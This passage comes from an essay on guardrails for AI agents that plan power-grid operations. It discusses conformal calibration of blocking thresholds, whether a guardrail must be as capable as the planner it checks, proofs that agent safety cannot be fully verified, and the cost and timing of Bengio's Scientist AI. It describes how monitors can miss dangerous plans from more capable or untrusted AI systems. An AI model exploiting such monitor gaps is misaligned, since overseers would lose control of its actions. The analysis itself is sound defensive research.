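Ray also studies guardrails that score each action and block those above a threshold, which engineers set by a method called conformal calibration. Suppose they have the scores of 19 plans that turned out to be harmful. If they block every plan that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19, they will miss a new harmful plan at most one time in 20 on average, provided that it comes from the same source as the old ones. Reducing the miss rate to one in 1,000 takes 999 harmful plans. With fewer, the method can guarantee that rate only if they block everything. A grid operator will never have nearly that many examples.

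### Whether the guardrail must match the planner

Another objection to these combinations is that a guardrail may have to be about as capable as the system it checks. If the planner has a more accurate model than the guardrail of how gas pipelines behave in the cold, it may propose a plan whose danger the guardrail cannot detect.

Worden's observation that a proof is easier to check than to find is a partial reply. A simple verifier can check the work of a much more capable planner if the planner must submit a proof that its plan is safe. But a dangerous plan doesn't come with a proof that it is dangerous, so a Scientist AI guardrail has to find the danger itself. The verifier can't do this for the guardrail, because it uses only the theories it is given.

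A less capable guardrail could still protect the hospital if its risk estimates rose whenever a plan was unlike anything in its data. It would refuse more plans than necessary, so the operator would burn more fuel. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, and a planner that searches for savings will often propose something new. For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a separate estimator of the guardrail's error and making the threshold stricter where that error may be large.

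The slot-machine experiment from 2024 does not answer the objection. The agent and its guardrails worked from the same observations and the same prior over the 1,024 possible patterns, so the agent had no information that the guardrails lacked. A useful next test would give the agent such information and measure how many more explosions follow.

Even a very capable guardrail would have limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that if danger depends on what programs do, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. Such an algorithm would have to solve a problem that computer scientists have proved no algorithm can solve in every case. The paper also shows that no finite list of forbidden programs is enough, because infinitely many programs are dangerous.

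These results are weaker than the title suggests. They don't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program and some harmless ones, a tradeoff that may be acceptable. They also concern arbitrary programs, whereas the winter plan is an eight-hour schedule. In a finite model of the grid, a verifier could in principle check everything that could happen under the plan, although it might not finish before morning.

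### Cost and timing

The combined system may also be too expensive, or arrive too late for anyone to adopt it. By the April 2026 interview with Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million. It hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but training a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

Bengio replied that Scientist AI can reuse almost all the techniques and data behind current models, and that training it need not cost more than training an ordinary model. Asked why the leading companies had not invested more in the approach, he said he didn't think they really understood it, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He added that competition may also keep them focused on small improvements to their current methods. When Wiblin suggested that a company that had fallen behind might be more willing to try a different method, Bengio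 called the idea plausible. He answered the worry about timing by arguing that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it does not show that the research would be finished in time.

Proofs are likely to become easier to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical for many systems where it used to take too much labour, though it does not expect verification to remove every risk. In the chain for the grid, this would help most at the fourth step, because a proof checker cannot verify that a theory or its translation is right. Bengio urges companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, and an operator should be similarly careful about letting an untrusted AI write the world model used to check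 its own plans.

The engineers' time could be a tighter constraint than computing. They could not read dozens of new theories every evening before the gas units were due to shut down, but they could audit a library of theories during the summer and let Scientist AI update only the theories' weights each night. A new theory that came up in January would count as unproved until somebody had time to examine it.

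Operators could also adopt parts of the chain separately. For example, an operator could write coded rules for its gas units now and add a Predictor when one became available. Companies competing to release general-purpose agents have less reason to accept the extra cost and the refused plans. Worden proposes that governments define safety criteria for AI systems and require certification, so that competitors face the same costs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards, and in fields like these a developer who can't show that a system is safe may not be allowed to sell it.
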